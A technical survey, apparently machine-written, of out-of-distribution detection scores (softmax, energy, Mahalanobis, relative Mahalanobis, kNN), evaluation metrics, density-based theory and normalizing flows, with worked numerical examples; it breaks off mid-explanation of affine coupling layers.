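# Simple density and distance scores for out-of-distribution detection as feature extractors improve

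## What the detectors measure and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model learned from. A network trained to tell ten kinds of object apart will assign one of its ten labels to any image, even an X-ray, often with high confidence. A detector runs alongside the network and gives each input a score. If the score is too high, the system can pass the input to a person or decline to answer. One of the easiest ways to build a detector is to reuse an existing network. The network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its feature vector, and the detector measures how far that vector lies from the feature vectors of the training data.

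The measurement can be very crude, such as fitting a single Gaussian (the bell curve extended to many dimensions) or looking up the nearest training vectors. If the features are good enough, that may be all a detector needs. Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Back to the Basics*, expected detectors that work on top of any classifier to improve automatically as classifiers do. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, ask whether elaborate detectors still justify their complexity on the features of modern pretrained networks. That question is separate from whether simple scores improve, because they could improve every year and still trail the richer density models (mixtures, diffusion models, or normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that give an exact density) by the same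 margin.

### In-distribution, near and far

In-distribution (ID) data are inputs from the distribution used to fit the detector, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from some other distribution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark suite. A distribution is OOD if, for any share of its probability below 100%, some region contains more than that share and practically none of the ID probability. In their example, a photograph of a car is OOD relative to a dataset of animals. The definition covers inputs together with their labels, but a detector in use receives only the input.

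Benchmarks use a looser definition. They take one dataset as ID and use others whose classes do not appear in it as OOD. Membership therefore depends on the label, so Zhang and colleagues count a blurred photograph of a dog as ID for a dog classifier. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) counts dogs of a breed missing from the training set as OOD, even though they are still dogs. The distance between feature vectors cannot settle this disagreement, because it will be large for blurred dogs if the network maps them far from sharp ones, even when the benchmark counts both as ID.

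Near-OOD data closely resemble the ID data, while far-OOD data hardly resemble them at all. In the standard example, the ID data are CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks. CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in a hundred other classes, is near-OOD, and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, is far-OOD. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), attributed the difference to the kind of shift, with near-OOD sets changing only what the images depict (semantic shift) and far-OOD sets also changing their style or domain (covariate shift). This explanation works for CIFAR-10 but less well for ImageNet, the standard large image dataset, whose thousand classes are so varied that almost any photograph resembles some of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the ImageNet test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. They put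 SSB-hard and NINCO, two collections of objects from classes outside the thousand, in the near group, and iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures and OpenImage-O in the far group. "Near-OOD" on ImageNet therefore partly means that a set was hard for the detectors of 2023, and a better feature extractor could make the same images easy to detect.

### Where the features come from

The feature extractor, or backbone, is the network that turns an input into a vector. In a supervised extractor, which is trained to predict class labels, the vector usually comes from the penultimate layer, just before the class outputs. Kuan and Mueller used two such extractors, a ResNet-50 that gives 2,048 numbers per image and a Swin Transformer that gives 1,024. Self-supervised extractors learn from images without labels. DINOv2 learns to give matching outputs for different crops of one image, and MAE learns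 to fill in hidden patches. Image-text extractors such as CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with their captions. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares self-supervised and image-text extractors that are frozen, meaning that their weights are left unchanged.

An input counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to the data used to compute the detector's mean, covariance or list of neighbours. In the older set-up, the network was trained only on the ID training images. CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on enormous collections that may well contain cats, trucks and house numbers, so their training data may include thousands of images similar to an input that counts as OOD.

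### Scores read from a classifier's outputs

Before anyone measured distances between features, the obvious place to look was the classifier's own confidence. A classifier ends by producing one number per class, the logits $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{i} e^{f_i(x)}}.$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, as a detector, with lower values marking more suspect inputs. They reported that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average maximum probability of 91%. The score can still be useful if real digits get higher values than noise, but it cannot be read as the probability that the prediction is correct.

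Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Take one input with logits (12, 7, 7) and another with (7, 2, 2). Both get a top probability of 0.987, although every logit of the second input is five lower. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep that overall level with the energy score,

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T},$$

where $T$ is a temperature, usually 1. The two inputs now get energies of about −12.01 and −7.01, and the higher energy marks the more anomalous one. With $T=1$ the scores stand in a simple relation: the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. ID inputs tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so adding the two together cancels much of the signal.

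Liu and colleagues describe energy as aligned with the probability density of the data, because training tends to lower the energy of training inputs. This link is loose, because adding the same number to all of an input's logits does not change the usual training loss, so the loss does not fix the level of the energy score. Output scores also need a classifier for the ID classes, which a frozen self-supervised network lacks. Kuan and Mueller raise a more basic objection to softmax confidence. It reflects how close an input lies to the boundary between classes, and an input can lie far from both that boundary and all the training data.

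### Gaussian distances

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, went back one layer, from the outputs to the features. Write $z$ for the feature vector of an input. From $N$ labelled training vectors, $N_c$ of them in class $c$, one computes a mean for each class and one covariance matrix that all the classes share:

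$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top.$$

The score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean:

$$\mathrm{MD}(z)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ measures distance in units of the data's own spread. (Most papers call the squared quantity the distance, and squaring does not change which of two inputs scores higher.)

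Suppose there is one class with two uncorrelated features, mean (0, 0), and variances 4 and 0.25, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 3²/4 = 2.25 from the mean, and the point (0, 1.5) has 1.5²/0.25 = 9. The second point is more anomalous, even though its Euclidean distance from the mean is half that of the first, because the data vary much less in its direction. It lies three standard deviations from the mean, while the first point lies one and a half.

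The link to density takes one line. The logarithm of a Gaussian density in $d$ dimensions is

$$\log p(z)=-\tfrac12\,(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)\;-\;\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma\;-\;\tfrac d2\log 2\pi,$$

and only the first term depends on $z$. Ranking inputs by Mahalanobis distance is therefore the same as ranking them by Gaussian density, lowest density first. In the example the densities are about 0.052 at (3, 0) and 0.0018 at (0, 1.5), a ratio of 29. With several classes the shared covariance matters, since it makes the last two terms equal for every class and the closest class is then also the one with the highest density. A separate covariance for each class would spoil this, and it would be hard to estimate anyway: a covariance in 2,048 dimensions has about 2.1 million free entries, and a thousand images of one class cannot pin them down.

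Lee and colleagues chose this model because of its connection to softmax classifiers. If every class is Gaussian with the same $\Sigma$, the term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ occurs in every class's density and cancels when Bayes' rule is used to compute the class probabilities. What remains is linear in $z$, which is the form of a softmax classifier's last layer. The converse does not hold, because a softmax classifier can work well on features that are far from Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues say only that trained features might have this shape. The cancellation seems a better argument for their score, because the cancelled term grows as $z$ moves away from all the classes, and Mahalanobis distance retains it.

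The full Mahalanobis detector adds two steps to the basic formula. It slightly changes each input to raise its confidence score, and it takes a weighted sum of scores from several layers. A published result labelled "Mahalanobis" may include these steps or use only the basic formula.

### Without labels, and relative to the whole

Where there are no class labels there are no class means. The label-free version fits one Gaussian to everything. Barkley and colleagues write it as

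$$\Sigma_0=\frac1N\sum_i (z_i-\mu_0)(z_i-\mu_0)^\top+\lambda I,\qquad \mathrm{MD}_0(z)=(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0),$$

where $\mu_0$ is the mean of all the training vectors. The small constant $\lambda$ adds a little variance in every direction. Without it, a direction in which the training features do not vary at all would make the matrix impossible to invert.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, combine the two distances. Their relative Mahalanobis distance is

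$$\mathrm{RMD}(z)=\min_c \mathrm{MD}_c(z)-\mathrm{MD}_0(z),$$

with $\mathrm{MD}_c$ the squared distance to class $c$ and no $\lambda$ in the overall covariance. Up to a factor and a constant, this is a log-likelihood ratio: how much better the best class Gaussian explains the input than one Gaussian for all the data does. Ren and colleagues point out that either Gaussian could give way to a stronger density model without changing the idea.

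The three scores can disagree completely. Consider an example with two equally common classes and two uncorrelated features. The first feature separates the classes, with means −5 and 5 and variance 1 within each class. The second has mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes. The overall variance of the first feature is then 1 + 25 = 26, and the scores are as follows.

| Point | Class-conditional | Label-free | Relative |
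|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0), the centre of a class | 0 | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| (0, 0), midway between the classes | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| (5, 10), far out on the second feature | 100 | 100.96 | −0.96 |

Under the label-free score, the empty space between the classes counts as the most normal region. This is a risk of fitting a single Gaussian to clustered data, and how much it harms detection depends on how the extractor arranges the classes. Relative distance works well at the midpoint, but it gives (5, 10) the same score as the centre of a class, because the subtraction removes whatever the class Gaussians and the overall Gaussian have in common.

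Why accept that loss? The reason lies in the number of features. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write the distance as a sum over directions $u_i$, the eigenvectors of the covariance:

$$\mathrm{MD}_c(z)=\sum_i \frac{\big(u_i^\top(z-\mu_c)\big)^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along $u_i$. Every direction contributes about 1 for a typical ID input, however little it has to do with what the image depicts, and dividing by a small variance magnifies small deviations. Now give the toy example a thousand features like the second one. If they are Gaussian, their total contribution averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45, for ID inputs and for the midpoint alike, and the midpoint's extra 25 disappears in the noise. Subtracting $\mathrm{MD}_0$ removes the thousand irrelevant terms. Ren and colleagues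 saw the same pattern in real features with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data: the two sets differed along the 120 directions of largest variance and looked alike along the rest. Relative distance therefore suits near-OOD data that differ along the directions separating the classes. The price is that it can miss inputs that are strange in some other way.

### Nearest neighbours

The kNN score assumes no shape for the data. Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every feature vector to length 1, a normalization step that later matters for Gaussian scores too, and take the distance to the $k$-th nearest training vector:

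$$r_k(z)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert_2 .$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest of the $n$ training vectors, and a large distance marks an anomaly. Kuan and Mueller instead use the average cosine distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance and Euclidean distance rank neighbours in the same order, so the main difference is the averaging. Neither version needs class labels once the extractor is trained.

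The distance estimates density in the following sense. A ball around $z$ that just reaches the $k$-th neighbour contains a fraction $k/n$ of the training data, and density is probability divided by volume. Vectors of length 1 with $m$ components lie on the surface of a sphere, which has $m-1$ dimensions, so the volume grows as $r_k^{\,m-1}$ and the estimate is

$$\hat p(z)=\frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k(z)^{m-1}},$$

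with $c$ a constant. A larger radius always means a lower estimate, so ranking by $r_k$ is ranking by estimated density. The two-dimensional example shows the method at work without any covariance matrix. With a million training points from that Gaussian, no rescaling to length 1 and $k=10$, the radius comes to about 0.008 at (3, 0) and 0.042 at (0, 1.5). Plain distances to neighbours reproduce the Mahalanobis ordering, because the training points are sparser around the second point.

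The estimate is less reliable as a density in feature spaces of realistic size. Sun and colleagues cite a convergence result whose error bound contains the terms $(k/n)^{1/(m-1)}$ and $\sqrt{1/k}$. Their ImageNet set-up has $k$ = 1,000 neighbours, $n$ ≈ 1.2 million training images and $m$ = 2,048 features. The first term is then 0.997, but the bound is only informative if that term is near zero. Even if the features varied in only 20 dimensions, it would be about 0.7. The estimate may still order inputs well, which is all a detector needs, but the theorem does not show why it would.

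### AUROC and FPR@95

These scores are on different scales, so comparing them requires a measure that ignores scale. The usual one is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs detected against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows that this area equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as more anomalous than a random ID input, with ties counting one half.

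Suppose that four ID inputs score 0.4, 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0, and three OOD inputs score 1.5, 4.2 and 9.0. The OOD score of 1.5 exceeds two of the ID scores, and 4.2 and 9.0 exceed all four, so ten of the twelve pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. If the middle OOD input had scored 3.0, its tie with the highest ID score would count as one half, and the AUROC would be 9.5/12, or 0.79. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the constants in the Gaussian log-density don't affect it, and $r_k$ gives the same result as the density estimate built from it. The AUROC is also the same whichever group is called positive, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note.

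A deployed detector needs a threshold, and FPR@95 measures performance at a single threshold. Liu et al. and Sun et al. set the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass, then report the share of OOD inputs that also pass, so lower is better. With 100 ID images, the threshold sits just above the 95th lowest score. If 60 of 200 OOD images fall below it, FPR@95 is 30%. Setting this threshold takes no OOD data, so an engineer could set it before deployment. Lee et al. report the complement, the share of OOD inputs caught at that threshold, which would be 70% here.

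Zhang and colleagues instead treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two conventions can give very different values for the same detector. A detector that separates nine tenths of the OOD inputs perfectly but cannot tell the remaining tenth from ID data has an AUROC of 0.95. Under the convention of Liu and Sun, 95% of the confusable tenth is accepted as ID, so FPR@95 is 9.5%. Under the definition of Zhang and colleagues, the threshold has to catch half of the confusable tenth, which means also flagging half of all ID inputs, so FPR@95 is 50%. Comparing FPR@95 figures from different papers requires knowing which definition each one used.

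Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are in practice. If one input in a thousand is OOD and the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, then for every thousand inputs the detector raises about 50 false alarms and catches at most one OOD input, even if its AUROC is close to 1.

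## What theory says about flagging low-density inputs

Mahalanobis and kNN distances rank inputs by an estimate of ID density, which flow and diffusion models also estimate. A richer model may estimate the true density more accurately, but that only helps if the true density is a good guide to which inputs are OOD. That depends on where the OOD data lie, which nobody knows when fitting the detector, and on the coordinates used to describe the inputs.

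### When low density is the best criterion

Write $p_I$ for the ID density and $p_O$ for the OOD density. Someone who knew both should rank inputs by the likelihood ratio

$$r(x)=\frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)}.$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, thresholding this ratio catches the largest possible share of OOD inputs at every rate of false alarms. It therefore also gives the highest possible AUROC. The proportion $\alpha$ of OOD inputs in the stream makes no difference to the ranking, because Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input is OOD as

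$$\pi(x)=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{r(x)}},$$

which rises whenever $r$ rises.

To justify fitting a diffusion model to features, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ask when ID density alone ranks inputs the same way as the ratio $r=p_O/p_I$. If the OOD data are uniform, $p_O$ is a constant $c$ and $r=c/p_I$. The ratio is then largest where the ID density is lowest, so no detector does better than one that flags the lowest-density inputs first. A uniform distribution needs a bounded region, such as a box around all the features or the unit sphere. The OOD set in a benchmark is usually a few collections of recognizable things, and there is no obvious reason for their features to spread evenly over a box.

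Ranking by low density is optimal whenever $r=g(p_I)$ for some decreasing function $g$, or equivalently $p_O=p_I\,g(p_I)$, so the OOD data need not be exactly uniform. This condition means that points with equal ID density also have equal OOD density, and that the ratio grows as the ID density falls. For example, suppose the ID data are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If the OOD data are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, the ratio is $\tfrac12e^{3x^2/8}$, which grows with distance from the mean. Ranking by low density is then optimal even though the OOD data are far from uniform. If the OOD variance is ¼ instead, the ratio is $2e^{-3x^2/2}$, which shrinks with distance, and ranking by low density is the worst possible choice.

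A shift in the mean is more realistic. If the OOD data have mean 3 and variance 1, the ratio is $e^{3x-4.5}$. The points 2 and −2 have the same ID density, but their ratios are about 4.5 and 0.00003. Ranking by the ratio gives an AUROC of 0.983, and ranking by low ID density gives only a slightly lower one, 0.967. Adding 999 features that have mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups leaves the best possible AUROC at 0.983, because they cancel in the ratio. But they dominate the ID density, so the AUROC from ranking by low density drops to about 0.56.

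A normalizing flow would not help here. The ID data are exactly Gaussian, so the Gaussian score already uses the true density, and a perfectly fitted flow would get the same 0.56. Doing better requires a guess about how OOD data differ from ID data. Relative Mahalanobis distance uses one such guess, and the CIFAR features that Ren and colleagues examined suggest that real near-OOD data may well resemble this example.

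### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose $x$ is uniform on [0, 1], so every point has density 1. If we describe the same points by $y=x^2$, the density of $y$ is $1/(2\sqrt y) = 1/(2x)$. The point $x=0.1$ now has density 5 and the point $x=0.9$ has density 0.56, so a density detector would score the second as more anomalous. With $y=\sqrt x$, the densities are 0.63 and 1.90, and the ranking reverses. Both maps are invertible, so they neither add nor remove information about the points.

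The general rule is the change-of-variables formula. For an invertible map $f$ with Jacobian determinant $\det J_f$, which measures how much $f$ stretches volume near $x$,

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=\frac{p_X(x)}{|\det J_f(x)|}.$$

An invertible re-encoding of the data lowers density where it spreads points out and raises it where it squeezes them together, so it can change which inputs fall below a density threshold. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density thresholds therefore violate a principle they take from classification. A photograph shows the same object whichever invertible encoding stores it, so with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether it counts as an anomaly should not depend on the encoding.

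How badly? Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable map can produce any ranking at all. Choose any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number. Leave every coordinate alone except the last, and replace that one by

$$z_D=\int_0^{x_D}\frac{p_X(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt.$$

This map stretches volume by $p_X/s$, so the density in the new coordinates is $p_X$ divided by $p_X/s$, which equals $s$, the score chosen beforehand. This holds even if $s$ ranks every anomaly as normal. Requiring the features to follow a fixed distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, does not prevent this. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that swaps the densities of an inlier and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

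In one of their examples, which uses no contrived map, they generate an image of almost entirely near-black pixels with a few white ones. The white pixels are rare, but they fill such a small part of colour space that their density is about 10⁻³, the same as that of the near-black ones. The only pixels with lower density, 10⁻⁴, are a particular dark grey that a viewer would hardly notice.

Likelihood ratios don't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides $p_O$ and $p_I$ by the same determinant. Järve and colleagues conjecture that some change of coordinates always makes the OOD data uniform, which would make ID density an optimal score. Le Lan and Dinh's construction for flattening a distribution does this when the OOD density is positive on a convex region. It scales volume by $p_O$, so the ID density in the new coordinates is $p_I/p_O$, the inverse of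 the optimal score. But building the map requires knowing $p_O$, and if $p_O$ were known, the likelihood ratio could be used directly.

A feature extractor is also a change of coordinates, and usually not an invertible one. Two networks can arrange the same images so differently that even perfect density models of their features would assign the lowest density to different images, so what counts as an outlier depends on the extractor. Applying an invertible linear map to the features doesn't change the density ranking, because the map scales volume equally everywhere. It also leaves Mahalanobis distance unchanged once the mean and covariance are recomputed, but it can change plain distances to neighbours. If an extractor maps two images to the same vector, no detector that uses only its features can tell them apart.

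Density may still work well on real features. Nobody trains an extractor to disguise anomalies, and training on class labels or captions puts related images close together, which is a kind of prior knowledge about what matters. Le Lan and Dinh show that the quality of the density model alone cannot guarantee good detection. Their argument is a reason to expect larger gains from changing the features than from changing the density model, but it doesn't establish how large those gains would be.

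### What the training points leave open

In practice the true density is unknown, and a flow learns one by maximizing the likelihood of its training points. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, prove that this objective says very little about OOD inputs. Given any bounded density $p$, any finite training set and any finite set of OOD points, there is another density $p'$ that equals $p$ at every training point and is as high as one likes at every OOD point. (The two sets must not share a point.)

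The proof constructs a new density that equals $p$ near the training points and is as high as desired around the OOD points. Since $p$ is bounded, the probability inside small balls around the training points shrinks to zero with their volume, so some radius leaves at most half the probability inside. Setting the density to zero outside these balls frees at least half the total probability. Packing that probability into tiny balls around the OOD points gives a density of at least $c$ there if those balls have a total volume of at most $1/(2c)$.

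For example, suppose $p$ is uniform on [0, 1], with training points at 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 and one OOD point at 0.45. A second density could equal 1 within 0.01 of each training point, which uses 0.08 of the probability, and spread the other 0.92 evenly over an interval of width 0.01 around 0.45. Its density at the OOD point is 92, but the likelihood of the training set is the same as under $p$.

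Fresh ID data would expose this model, because most of them would land where $p'$ is zero, but a less extreme model would pass that test. It keeps 99% of the original density and spreads the remaining 1% of the probability over tiny balls around the OOD points. The log-likelihood of ID inputs outside the balls drops by only 0.01, too little to notice, while the density at the OOD points can still be enormous. A good likelihood on held-out ID data is therefore no evidence that a model gives low density to OOD data.

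A model's inductive bias, its built-in preference among solutions that fit the data equally well, determines whether it gives low density to out-of-distribution inputs. Kirichenko and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on photographs of faces. One density might cover faces under small changes of brightness and noise, while another might cover all smooth, structured images, including house numbers. Both can give the training photographs the same likelihood, but the flows they trained on pixels seemed to prefer the second kind.

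A single Gaussian cannot have a spike in density at a distant OOD point, because its mean and covariance fix its density everywhere and that density falls steadily in every direction from the mean. But this rigidity can also cause errors, such as when a Gaussian fitted to two separate classes gives its highest density to the empty space between them. A more flexible model can assign low density to that space, but the training points do not guarantee that it will.

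### Typical sets

Another concern in high dimensions is that the region of highest density may contain hardly any data. A standard Gaussian in 2,048 dimensions, the number of features a ResNet-50 produces, has its highest density at the mean. But the squared distance of a sample from the mean averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 64, so nearly all samples lie in a thin shell of radius about 45. The density at the mean is $e^{1024}$ times the density in the shell, yet almost no samples fall near the mean because the volume at radius $\rho$ grows as $\rho^{2047}$.

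Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed this as the reason why flows trained on photographs can give higher density to house numbers without ever generating one. An input can have very high density and still be unlike anything the model would produce. They replace the density threshold with membership in the typical set, the inputs whose negative log density is close to its average $H$, called the entropy:

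$$\big|-\log p(x)-H\big|\le\epsilon.$$

For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ directions, the condition becomes

$$\tfrac12\left|\,d-\frac{\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right|\le\epsilon,$$

a shell of radius $\sigma\sqrt d$. The test flags inputs that are too close to the mean as well as inputs that are too far away. In their procedure the average log density of the training data supplies $H$, and resampling held-out ID data sets $\epsilon$. It can also average the log density over a batch of inputs, which makes small shifts easier to detect but requires the whole batch to come from one source.

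The second side of the test helps when, for example, OOD data share the mean of the 2,048-feature Gaussian but have half its standard deviation in every direction. Their squared distances are about 512, so a Mahalanobis score ranks them all as more normal than the ID data. Its AUROC is near 0, while the typicality test separates the two groups almost perfectly. But the test misses OOD inputs whose density is ordinary. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when the typical set of the OOD data lies inside that of the model. In the shifted Gaussian with 1,000 features, the shift adds only 9 to a squared distance that already varies by about 45, so most OOD inputs stay inside the shell.

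Typicality also depends on the choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh point out that if a map makes the ID data uniform, every point has the same density in the new coordinates, so every point is typical and the test flags nothing.

Errors in the fitted density are another possible explanation. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, report that Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) rejected the typical-set account as implausible and argued that tiny estimation errors could cause the failures even when ID and OOD data do not overlap. Whether richer density models can solve the problem depends on this overlap. If there is none, the true ID density is zero at every OOD input, in any invertible coordinates, and a good enough fit would detect them all, but if the data do overlap, even a perfect fit can rank OOD inputs badly. Le Lan and Dinh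 doubt that the overlap is ever exactly zero, since any Gaussian noise would create some.

A detector can work well without an accurate density. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that certain energy-based models give lower likelihood to outliers that flows fail to detect, although its experiments indicate that these models' densities at OOD points can be inaccurate.

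### Which detection problems are learnable

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no algorithm can work for every kind of OOD data. Detection is learnable for a set of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions if one algorithm, given only ID samples, approaches the lowest error its family of rules allows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the set. If the set contains all pairs, detection is not learnable for any family with more than one way to divide inputs into ID and OOD.

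Overlap between the ID and OOD distributions is one obstacle to learning OOD detection. Suppose the ID data are uniform on [0, 2] and the OOD data are uniform on [1, 3]. Between 1 and 2, the best decision depends on the proportion $\alpha$ of OOD inputs, and is to accept if ID inputs are more common and reject if OOD inputs are. The lowest achievable error is half the smaller of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. This minimum rises until $\alpha = 1/2$ and then falls, whereas the error of any fixed rule is linear in $\alpha$, so no single rule achieves the minimum at every $\alpha$. Fang and colleagues derive a necessary condition for learnability from this observation. The best error at each $\alpha$ must equal the weighted average of the best ID error and the best OOD error. That average is zero here, so the example fails the condition.

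AUROC does not depend on $\alpha$, but the 2024 extension by Fang and colleagues proves a similar impossibility for it. Suppose the OOD data are all at a point $a$ in one case and all at another point $b$ in a second case, and that both points also occur in the ID data. The best ranking puts $a$ last in the first case and $b$ last in the second. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which ranking to choose.

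*Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) gives an even shorter argument about fixed scores. Suppose one score ranks $x$ as more normal than $y$ and another does not. If every ID input is $x$ and every OOD input is $y$, the first score has an AUROC of 1 and the second at most 0.5. Changing the order of even one pair of inputs therefore makes a score worse for some problem. The argument leaves out that real detectors are refitted when the ID data change, so it is better read as a warning against claims of universal improvement than as a comparison of kNN with flows.

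Ruling out overlap between ID and OOD data does not guarantee that detection is learnable either. For detectors built on fully connected networks, including those that use softmax or energy scores, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable for a large enough network if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition in principle, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of CIFAR size, so the result guarantees little at realistic sample sizes. With one ID class and finitely many inputs, learnability also requires the family of detectors to contain almost every possible rule. A threshold on a single Gaussian can accept only an ellipsoid, so it fails this requirement. Worst-case learnability thus requires flexibility, but the construction of Kirichenko and colleagues shows how a flexible model can put density in the wrong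 place. Nearest-neighbour methods fall between these two cases, since the region they accept can take almost any shape but has to stay close to training points.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They also consider a weaker kind of learning, in which the algorithm always stops eventually but the number of samples it needs may depend on the ID distribution. Even this is impossible if all one knows is that ID and OOD data do not overlap. Further assumptions change the answer:

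| What is known besides the lack of overlap | Samples needed may vary | One sample size for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ | Learnable | Learnable if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| A limit on how abruptly the ID or the OOD density changes | Learnable | Learnable if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| A convex ID region and an ID distribution with a density | Learnable | Not learnable in two or more dimensions |

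With a gap of τ, the learner is essentially a nearest-neighbour detector. It accepts an input that lies within τ of some training point and rejects the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, because all OOD inputs lie farther away, and it wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs as training points fill the ID region. Fang and colleagues likewise note that, under such a gap, the kNN detector of Sun and colleagues succeeds with enough data if the feature space is closed and bounded and the ID classes are learnable. This is probably the best theoretical support a simple score has, and it covers far-OOD data. But the detector can need a great deal of data. If the ID data fill a 20-dimensional cube whose sides are ten times τ, covering the cube takes more than 10²¹ balls of radius τ, whereas ImageNet has 1.2 million training images. Real features occupy much less of their space than that, though how much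 less has to be measured.

Under Hölder continuity, a density changes by at most $Cr^\gamma$ between points a distance $r$ apart, for known constants $C$ and $\gamma$. This allows some near-OOD detection even without a gap between the ID and OOD data. If the OOD density is Hölder continuous, it is zero at every training point and small nearby, so a distance rule that accepts small balls around the training points accepts few OOD inputs. However, a learner cannot check this assumption from the training data. If instead the ID density is Hölder continuous, any point with ID density above $\eta$ lies at least $(\eta/C)^{1/\gamma}$ from the OOD data. A learner can then estimate the ID density and accept the regions where it exceeds a threshold.

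To apply these theorems to DINOv2 features, an engineer would have to know τ or $C$ for OOD images that nobody has seen yet. Even then, the theorems would not predict which practical detector will have the higher AUROC. Given a wide gap and unlimited data, a nearest-neighbour rule and a flow accurate enough to give almost no density to anything beyond the gap would both succeed. With a million images and a particular extractor, the ranking depends on where real OOD images land among the features and how each fitted model behaves there, which only experiments can show.

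## Experiments with density models trained on raw pixels

A density-based detector can work without a feature extractor by learning the density of the pixels themselves and flagging images with low density. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994, long before anyone could model photographs well. Normalizing flows eventually made it practical, but later experiments found that a flow can model its training images well and still detect OOD images far worse than chance.

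### How a flow computes a density

The invertible network $f$ of a normalizing flow turns an image $x$ into a latent vector $z=f(x)$ of the same length. Training adjusts the network until the latent vectors of the training images roughly follow a standard Gaussian, whose density $p_Z$ has a simple formula. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of any image exactly:

$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log|\det J_f(x)|.$$

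The first term is large when the latent vector lies near the origin, and the second, the volume term, is large when $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Training maximizes their sum over the training images.

The difficulty is the determinant. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so the Jacobian has 9.4 million entries, and computing its determinant for every image at every training step would be far too slow. RealNVP and Glow, the two flows in most of these experiments, avoid this with affine coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, copies one and changes the other:

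$$y_{\text{id}}=x_{\text{id}},\qquad y_{\text{change}}=\big(x_{\text{change}}+t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\odot e^{s(x_{\text{id}})}.$$

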